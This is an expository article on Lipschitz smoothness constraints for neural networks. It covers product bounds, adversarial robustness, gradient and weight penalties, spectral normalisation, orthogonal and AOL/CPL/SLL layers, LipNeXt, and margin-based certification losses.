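# Smoothness constraints on neural networks: Lipschitz regularisation, robustness and predictability

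## What it means for a network to be smooth

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer's output may be a score for each possible label, a forecast, or a command to a motor. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on example data.

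A network with K layers is a chain of mappings, φ(x) = φₖ(… φ₂(φ₁(x)) …). The lists of numbers that pass between layers are the network's internal representations, and the space that contains them is its latent space, where every input has a position. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that images that strongly excited a random combination of units in an image classifier had as much in common as images that strongly excited a single unit. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

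A smoothness constraint limits how far the output, or the position in latent space, can move when the input changes a little. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term", but most of the research relies on one precise version, named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

### The Lipschitz condition

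A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs. If L is 1, the output never moves further than the input did. If L is 100, a change of 0.01 in the input may shift the output by a whole unit.

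This constant is global because it covers the entire input space. A local constant covers only inputs near one point and can be far smaller. Some functions have only local constants. For example, x² has no global constant because its slope keeps growing, but its constant between −1 and 1 is 2. Dot-product attention, the core operation in today's language models, also has no global constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

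For classifiers, the condition applies to the scores, not to the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the label jumps at a decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one answer can be Lipschitz in the strict sense. The term "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

The Lipschitz constant, L, can be expressed in terms of the network's derivatives. For a very small step δ away from x, the output moves by roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at x. How much a matrix stretches a vector depends on the vector's direction, and the largest stretch in any direction is the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value. In two dimensions, a matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the spectral norm is the ellipse's longest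 radius. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses a theorem of Rademacher to state that L is the smallest number that the Jacobian's spectral norm never exceeds anywhere in the input space. This is because each short step along a straight line from x to x′ moves the output by at most L times the length of the step, so the whole line moves it by at most L times the distance from x to x′. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but the kinks take up no volume and do not affect the result.

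A low constant is easy to get and may be worthless. A function that gives the same output for every input has a constant of zero. Rosca and colleagues therefore also discuss the bi-Lipschitz condition, which adds a floor to the ceiling:

K₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂‖x − x′‖.

The upper limit stops the function from tearing neighbours apart, and the lower limit stops it from collapsing different inputs into one.

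### The choice of norm

The double bars denote a norm, and the choice of norm determines what counts as a small change. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign.

Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in l-infinity but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in l2. Flipping the single pixel is therefore the smaller change in l2 but the larger one in l-infinity.

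A guarantee in one norm becomes much weaker when converted to the other. If a network's l2 constant is 1, a change of ε in every pixel of an MNIST digit may still move the output by up to 28ε. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor is about 388. The most a matrix can stretch its input also depends on the norm. It is the spectral norm when l2 measures both input and output, and the largest sum of absolute values along any row when l-infinity measures both. Luo and colleagues therefore define a constant with two indices, one for the input's norm and one for the output's. Neither l2 nor l-infinity measures how different two pictures look to a person.

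### Multiplying the layers

Because a network is a chain, a limit on each layer gives a limit on the whole. If f has constant L and g has constant M, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ M‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ML‖x − x′‖,

so applying g after f stretches distances by at most ML. For a layer's matrix multiplication the constant is the spectral norm of its weights, since the added constants cancel in the difference. The ReLU's constant is 1. Other nonlinear functions have their own values: Luo and colleagues derive 1/4 for the sigmoid, which earlier papers had put at 1, and about 1.13 for the GELU. Multiplying all these numbers together gives a Lipschitz bound, a proven upper limit on the network's constant.

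The bound can be well above the network's true Lipschitz constant, as an example with two inputs shows. The first layer, W₁ = diag(3, 0.5), triples the first coordinate and halves the second. After a ReLU, the second layer, W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6. But the network multiplies a positive first coordinate by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a positive second coordinate by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its true constant is 1.5. No input is stretched by a factor of 6, because the first layer stretches most along one axis and the second layer along the other. The local constant can be even lower than 1.5. It is zero where both coordinates are negative, because the ReLU outputs zeros there.

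In real networks the gap widens with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, which were small enough that a search over a fine grid of inputs could closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Constant by grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

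At ten layers the bound is more than a thousand times too high. They explain this the same way as in the toy example: the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLU in between can align them only slightly. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, they calculate that each ReLU makes the bound too high by a further factor of about π, or roughly 100 over five layers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds a second cause, which is that the product bound holds for any nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant 1 and so doesn't use the fact that the ReLU's slope is never negative.

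Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants remains a popular estimate because it takes little compute and never underestimates the true value. A small product therefore proves that a network is smooth, but a network with a large product may be smooth too.

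### Smoothness in inputs, in parameters and in latent space

So far, smoothness has meant how a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs, but deep learning papers also use "smooth" for the response to changes in the weights. This second property is usually called flatness. A trained network is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change the loss. For a linear model the two properties are nearly the same, because changing w affects the product wx in the same way as changing x. This partly holds for a deep network's first layer, where the weights and input interact only through the product W₁x. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses that structure to bound the gradient with respect to the inputs at the training points by the gradient with respect to the parameters.

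The link between flatness and input sensitivity is weaker than it looks. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the network's measured flatness but not the function it computes. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that flatness controls average input sensitivity if the measure discounts such rescalings. Even then, it does so only locally. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for one standard flatness measure that includes the model's confidence as a factor. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one label, the region counts as flat, whether or not the label is right. Attacks on image classifiers often ended in large flat regions where the model was confidently wrong.

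Generative models produce images, text or sound from latent codes, and their latent space is called smooth when nearby codes represent similar things. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) tests this by taking 100 pairs of real texts, moving from one text's code to the other's in 101 even steps, and decoding every point. In a smooth space, the text stays fluent throughout. *PoDAR* (2026), a study of audio models, adds noise to the codes and records how fast the sound degrades, but treats the result as a diagnostic, not a sufficient measure of quality.

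Latent smoothness in this sense overlaps with a low Lipschitz constant of the decoder, the part that turns codes into outputs, but a decoder can have one without the other. Suppose a decoder must produce two distinct families of images that lie a distance D apart. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the codes for the two families must lie at least D/L apart, and the codes between them decode to intermediate outputs. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (2026) concludes that a generator must be sharp somewhere to produce separate families with few blends. A low constant only makes neighbouring codes decode to outputs that are close in the chosen norm, which is a weaker property than similarity of meaning.

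### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Interest in the Lipschitz constants of neural networks grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs on them. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, posed the search for them as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong label, find the smallest change r, in the l2 norm, for which the network assigns that label to x + r, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They found such changes for every network and every image they tried. Some were invisible to the eye, and in one set of altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich". Brau and colleagues credit Biggio and co-workers with independently finding the same weakness in 2013, in the context of security.

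Adversarial changes lower accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. On MNIST, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for a cause of adversarial examples in the chain of layers. They computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, and got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three that follow. Multiplied together, these bounds allow a change to grow by a factor of nearly 800,000. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that they exist. The bounds also did not explain why an image that fools one network often fools another with different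 training data. Based on the finding, they briefly proposed penalising each layer's bound during training.

The best-known defence took another route. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit. In symbols, it looks for parameters that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of

max loss(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

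In practice, each training step attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. The attack finds only an approximate maximum, so training minimises a loss lower than the true worst case. As Brau and colleagues stress, the method therefore has no guarantee, and only tests against known attacks can show whether it has worked. It also puts no explicit limit on the Lipschitz constant, though it does discourage the loss from changing much near the training points.

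### Three claims to test

The case for smoothness constraints rests on the claims that smoother networks are more robust, more predictable and closer to human judgement.

Robustness is the most direct benefit of smoothness. A robust network's prediction stays the same when noise or an attacker disturbs the input. A known Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the prediction provably does not change.

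"Predictable" has three meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is sensible behaviour between known points. Suppose a network with a single output gives 0 at one input and 1 at another, and the inputs are a distance of 1 apart. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, its output at the midpoint must lie between 0 and 1. If the constant is 20, the output there could be anything from −9 to 10.

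It can also mean being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs should have low confidence when it classifies a lorry. An upper limit on sensitivity does not guarantee this, because a very smooth network may map the lorry to the same place in latent space as the cats, and no later step could then tell them apart. The lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition keeps them separate.

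Smoothness can also mean steady actions over time. If a robot's controller has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error of size δ changes its next command by at most Lδ. But each command affects what the sensors read next, so this per-step limit does not by itself keep the robot's path steady over many steps.

The claim about human judgement needs a different kind of evidence, because a smooth network can still have decision boundaries where no person would put them. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

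## How a network is made smooth

A smoothness constraint can act on the loss, the layers or the training algorithm, and Brau and colleagues classify methods accordingly. The choice also determines how much one can prove about the trained network. A penalty in the loss raises the loss of steep functions without excluding them, whereas some layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever their parameters.

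### Penalties on the gradient

The oldest method adds a gradient penalty to the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and Le Cun in the early 1990s. If ℓ(x) is the loss on a training input x, training minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

where ∇ₓℓ(x) is the gradient with respect to the input, not the parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The right norm for the gradient depends on the changes that the network should withstand. Against l2 changes it is the l2 norm. Against l-infinity changes it is the sum of the absolute values, because shifting every pixel by ε can raise a linear function by ε times that sum.

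Each training step differentiates twice. The first pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. The second pass is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replace it with a direct measurement of the slope. They compute the gradient's direction d, scaled to length 1, take a short step h = 0.01 along it, and penalise

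((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²,

treating d as fixed. This takes two ordinary passes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the shortcut was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. A penalised network took about 5 hours to train, against 2 hours for an undefended one and 11 to 12 for adversarial training. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33.

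The shortcut also detects some steepness that the exact gradient misses. Suppose the loss along some line is 0.1x + 100·max(0, x − 0.002). At x = 0 the slope is 0.1, so the exact penalty is almost zero, but the slope jumps to 100.1 just past x = 0.002. A step of 0.01 from x = 0 crosses this point and gives an average slope of 80.1. The shortcut checks only one direction and one distance, so it does not penalise steep regions elsewhere.

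For any change v no longer than ε, Finlay and Oberman show that

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖v‖·‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε),

where ω(ε) is the largest error that a straight-line approximation of the loss makes within that distance. The penalty shrinks the middle term, and only at training points. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly except for the simplest networks, so the inequality explains why the method might work but yields no certificate.

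A small input gradient of the loss may not mean that the network is flat at that point. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The softmax function produces these probabilities by exponentiating the network's scores and dividing each exponential by their sum. The input gradient of this loss is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input, p is the list of probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. If the network is confident and right, p − y is close to zero, so the gradient can be small even if J is large.

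Ross and Doshi-Velez found this problem with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. On MNIST the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and an attack that followed them left the images unchanged. But perturbations made for other networks still fooled the distilled one. Penalising J itself removes this loophole but requires more computation, since J has a row for every label.

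The gradient penalty is a relative of adversarial training. Suppose that an attacker may choose any v but pays ‖v‖²/(2δ) for it. If the loss is twice differentiable and its curvature never exceeds C, Finlay and Oberman show that the attacker's best result, after paying, is at most

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖², with λ = δ/(1 − δC),

provided that δ is below 1/C. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on what this attacker can achieve, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. ReLU networks have kinks, where no finite C exists, so for them the result is only a motivation.

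### Penalties on the weights

A limit on the weights holds over the whole input space, as the product bound does. The simplest weight penalty adds (λ/2)σ₁(W)² to the loss for each layer, where σ₁(W) is the layer's spectral norm. Its gradient with respect to W is λσ₁uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv. A training step on this penalty therefore reduces the stretch along v and does not change how W acts on directions orthogonal to v. LiResNet, an image classifier that *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses as a baseline, instead penalises the product of its blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants.

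Parseval networks use a stricter penalty,

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars stand here for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The term is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. A square matrix of this kind is orthogonal: it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and all its singular values are 1. The Parseval term thus raises small singular values as well as lowering large ones.

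Brau and colleagues point out that this penalty is an old algorithm in disguise. With β and the learning rate both set to 1/2, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W by

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which is the iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. Each singular value s becomes (3s − s³)/2. Starting from 0.5, the sequence runs 0.69, 0.87, 0.975, 0.999. A singular value of 3 would become −9 and then grow without limit, so W needs rescaling first, to a spectral norm of at most 1.

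In real training the iteration never finishes, because the classification loss pulls the weights in other directions and there is only time for a few steps after each update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, which may not be enough in a deep network. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 2.65 rather than 1. One can still measure the norms after training and compute a valid Lipschitz bound from them, but the penalty does not fix the bound's value in advance.

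### Spectral normalisation

Rather than discourage a large spectral norm, a layer can divide it out. Spectral normalisation uses W/σ in place of W, where σ is an estimate of W's spectral norm. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which starts with a random unit vector v and repeats two steps:

1. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
2. Multiply the result by Wᵀ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.

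Each round amplifies v most in the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction. For example, W could have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which give singular values of 3 and 1, and v could start at (1, 0).

| Rounds completed | Direction of v | Estimate ‖Wv‖ | True norm of W after dividing by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.236 | 1.342 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | 2.984 | 1.005 |
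| 2 | (41, 40) | 2.9998 | 1.0001 |

The direction of v converges on (1, 1). In each round, the part of v that points elsewhere shrinks ninefold relative to the part along (1, 1). Nine is the square of the ratio of the two singular values. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, the unwanted part would shrink by under 7% a round and convergence would be slow.

The extra computation during training is small. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) explains that one update changes the weights only slightly, so a program can store v and continue from it at the next update. One round per update, which takes two matrix-vector products, seems to be enough in practice.

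Every estimate in the table is below 3 because the matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than its spectral norm, so power iteration approaches the norm from below. Dividing the weights by an underestimate means the normalised layer's constant can slightly exceed 1, and a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 may then be invalid.

Division also scales all singular values by the same factor, so here 3 and 1 become 1 and 1/3, and more rounds do not fix this. Ten such layers with their weak directions aligned would shrink differences in that direction by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The network would satisfy the constraint, but by erasing information. Most of the stronger methods therefore aim for orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices.

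### Layers with a built-in bound

A third group of methods trains an unconstrained matrix θ and passes it through a fixed function Φ whose output always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The layer multiplies its input by Φ(θ). Ordinary gradient descent can train θ, and after training, most of these layers can compute Φ(θ) once and store it.

One choice of Φ is the matrix exponential. Let A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. Then

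exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. In two dimensions, the matrix A with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) gives a rotation by t radians. A program has to cut the series off somewhere. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) keep 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards, and first scale A so that its norm is at most 1. The missing terms then add up to at most about 0.01 during training and a few billionths afterwards.

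The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, gives an exactly orthogonal matrix without a series, but requires a matrix inverse. With the same two-dimensional A, it rotates by 2·arctan(t), which approaches but never reaches a half-turn as t grows. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses a nonzero vector. This rules out every reflection, though the transform can approximate any rotation as closely as desired.

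Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers, which Prach developed with Christoph Lampert, need neither a series nor an inverse. Training adjusts a matrix P, and the layer uses W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The proof that W never stretches a vector takes two lines. Write M for PᵀP. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², every vector w satisfies

wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ||wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) wᵢ².

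Now set w = Dv. The left side becomes ‖PDv‖², and on the right D cancels the sums in the brackets and leaves ‖v‖².

For the matrix in the power iteration example, PᵀP has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Each row sums to 9, so both diagonal entries of D are 1/3 and W = P/3, which power iteration would give in the limit. AOL reaches this result in one step and never underestimates the norm. In larger matrices, however, it may shrink W more than necessary, because taking absolute values ignores cancellation between entries. This doesn't happen if the columns of P are already perpendicular, and training seems to produce such matrices. In one trained layer that Prach inspected, JᵀJ was very close to the identity.

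Convex potential layers (CPL) build the nonlinear function σ, usually the ReLU, into the bound. The layer computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

This is a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input. The correction alone can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so adding the constants of the two parts would give a bound of 3. The minus sign and the repeated W reduce the bound to 1. The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖², where S is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, each between 0 and 1. The symmetric matrix WᵀSW/‖W‖² has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. In one dimension, with W = 1, b = 0 and σ = ReLU, the layer is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

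CPL gets ‖W‖ from power iteration and inherits the underestimate. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace it with the AOL rescaling:

x − 2WᵀQ⁻²D²σ(Wx + b),

where Q is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that the network learns, and D comes from applying the AOL formula to WᵀQ⁻¹. The same argument about eigenvalues applies, now with a bound that holds at every step of training.

### Why convolutions are harder

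Most image classifiers in this research use convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but the matrix is much larger than the kernel. For an image representation of 32 × 32 positions with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, which makes more than four billion entries. A 3 × 3 kernel for the same layer has 36,864 weights.

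The size of a kernel does not determine how much the convolution stretches its input. For example, the kernel (1, 1) adds each pixel in a row to its neighbour. As a vector, this kernel has length √2, but the convolution doubles a row of equal pixels.

Power iteration works well for convolutional layers, since it only needs products with W and Wᵀ, and both are convolutions. AOL also works for these layers. It computes its rescaling by convolving the kernel with itself, and the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the image.

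Exact orthogonality is the difficult case. Hu and colleagues show that, for a single channel and an image that wraps around at its edges, a small kernel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. The result can fail when the kernel is not small relative to the image. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves lengths. Orthogonal convolutions with several channels can do more, but their weights must satisfy conditions that link different positions in the kernel.

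Block orthogonal convolutions (BCOP) satisfy the conditions by making 2k − 1 matrices orthogonal with the Björck-Bowie iteration, then assembling them into a k × k kernel. Other layers work in Fourier space, where an image is a sum of waves. With one channel, a convolution multiplies each wave by a number. For example, the kernel (1, 1) doubles the constant wave and removes the one that alternates from pixel to pixel. With c channels, the convolution multiplies each wave by its own c × c matrix, and it is orthogonal if all these matrices are. Cayley layers make each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) instead replaces each matrix V with (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V, which it approximates with ten rounds of Newton's method. An s × s image has s² waves, so the computation grows with the size of the image as well as the number of channels.

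Prach timed the layers in the same convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, using one A100 graphics processor. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the training data) models with 16 to 32 million parameters completed in two hours.

| Layer | Source of the bound | Extra work after training | Epochs in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Residual form, power iteration | A second convolution | 522 |
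| AOL | Rescaling | None | 367 |
| SLL | Residual form, rescaling | A second convolution | 353 |
| SOC | Exponential series | Several convolutions | 201 |
| BCOP | Björck-Bowie iteration | None | 94 |
| Cayley | Matrix inverse for each wave | Fourier transforms | 70 |
| LOT | Newton's method for each wave | Fourier transforms | 11 |

Which layers train fastest depends on the size of the model. Among the smallest models, those with Cayley layers completed 356 epochs and those with BCOP only 127, while the largest LOT model did not fit into the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. These differences affect any comparison of accuracy, because a slower layer trains for fewer epochs in the same time.

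### Updates that keep the weights orthogonal

Instead of computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step, the training algorithm can start from an orthogonal W and make only moves that preserve orthogonality. A plain gradient step, W − αG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α the learning rate, would break the property at once. The corrected step has two parts:

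1. Keep only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, which is S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW). The discarded part would stretch or shrink W.
2. Replace W by W·exp(−αS).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, if W is a rotation, each update turns it by a small additional angle.

Mathematicians have long known such updates, but the exponential required too much computation for large networks. LipNeXt, the image classifier of Hu and colleagues, can approximate the exponential with a few terms of its series because large models train with small learning rates, around 0.001, which keep the matrix A in the exponent small. LipNeXt stops at A²/2 if the norm of A is below 0.05, at the third power if the norm is below 0.25 and at the fourth if it is below 1. It computes the full exponential only for larger norms. The overhead is at most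 five matrix multiplications per update.

Truncating at A²/2 multiplies lengths by up to 1 + a⁴/8, where a is the norm of A. When a is 0.05, the error is less than one part in a million, but it never makes a vector shorter, so it builds up over many thousands of updates. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ once per epoch and resets W to UVᵀ, which sets all singular values back to 1. It also averages its weights to stabilise training. The direct average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so every few updates the algorithm instead returns to an earlier W and applies half of the accumulated change.

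This approach works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, for which Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each of its blocks multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix. A shift only rearranges numbers, so the block preserves lengths. R determines which combinations of channels move. The shifts wrap around at the edges of the image, and the block adds a learned code for each position to retain information about location.

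LipNeXt trains much faster for its size than BRONet, a classifier that makes its convolutions orthogonal in Fourier space. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while a BRONet model with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. This is partly because LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles poorly at low precision.

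### Activations that preserve the gradient

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of signals and gradients, but this is of limited use if the activations, the nonlinear functions between layers of weights, shrink them. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and blocks their gradient during training. If half the units in each layer have negative inputs and the gradient is spread evenly across all units, its length falls by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers. An ordinary network can make up for this with larger weights, which the constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network rules out.

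Limiting each layer's spectral norm to 1 can restrict a ReLU network more than a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires. The absolute value function, for example, has slope −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and has a spectral norm of √2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has a norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and co-workers that no stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length.

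Sorting solves the problem. The MaxMin activation takes its inputs in pairs and outputs the larger number first. It only changes the order, so it preserves the length of its input, and in the backward pass it only reorders the gradient. With it, both layers can have norm 1 and still produce |x|:

x → (x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|.

The last step subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. GroupSort generalises the idea by sorting larger groups.

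LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it can do exactly what MaxMin does if the orthogonal layers on either side supply the right rotations. Rotating a pair (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of the two numbers. β-Abs runs faster than MaxMin on graphics processors, and β sets how nonlinear the network is.

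The ReLU is less harmful inside a residual layer. The one-dimensional CPL layer uses a single ReLU to compute −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Even so, Prach got better results in preliminary trials by placing MaxMin activations between CPL and SLL layers.

### Training for a wide margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still be fragile. Its certified radius in the l2 norm is its margin divided by √2, so tiny margins give tiny radii. Multiplying an ordinary network's last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten and doesn't move the decision boundaries. With the constant fixed at 1, margins are limited by the distance between images. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their margins can add up to at most √2·D, because their certified radii can add up to at most D.

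The loss function determines how training uses this budget. The simplest option is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·ε − M), where M is the correct label's score minus the highest other score and ε is the target certified radius. The loss is zero once M reaches √2·ε, which certifies the example at radius ε.

Prach and Lampert's smooth version has two settings, an offset u and a temperature t. It subtracts u from the correct label's score, divides all scores by t, computes the cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. If there are ten labels and the nine wrong ones have equal scores, the loss is

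t·ln(1 + 9e^((u − M)/t)).

The offset u is the margin to aim for, and the temperature t controls how sharply the loss drops once the network reaches it. When the margin M equals u, the loss is 2.30 at t = 1 and 0.58 at t = 1/4. When M exceeds u by 1, the loss is 1.46 at t = 1 and 0.04 at t = 1/4. At high temperature, training keeps widening margins that are already wide enough, which takes up capacity that harder examples could use. Prach's first experiments used t = 1/4 and u = √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. A larger offset gives larger certified radii and lower clean accuracy.

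GloRo, another method that Brau and colleagues describe, works for networks whose Lipschitz constant is not fixed. It adds an artificial label whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the network's current Lipschitz bound. The artificial label scores highest exactly when the margin is too small to certify the radius ε. Training on ordinary cross-entropy with this extra label therefore encourages a wider margin or a lower L. EMMA, the loss that LipNeXt uses, gives each competing label its own offset, so that training mainly widens the margin over the label currently closest to winning.

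### Constraints on latent space

If every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, so is the mapping from the input to each latent space. Other methods constrain only one representation.

Contractive autoencoders, which Finlay and Oberman list among the uses of gradient penalties, date from 2011. An autoencoder consists of an encoder h, which compresses an input into a latent code, and a decoder g, which reconstructs the input from the code. The contractive version minimises

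‖x − g(h(x))‖² + λ‖J(x)‖²,

where J is the encoder's Jacobian and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. This sum is never smaller than the square of the spectral norm. By itself the penalty would map every input to the same code. The reconstruction error prevents this, so the encoder stays sensitive mainly in the directions in which the training data vary. As with other gradient penalties, the limit applies only at training points. The encoder can also evade it by producing codes a tenth as large, which the decoder then multiplies by ten. Using the same weights for both, transposed in the decoder, blocks that escape.

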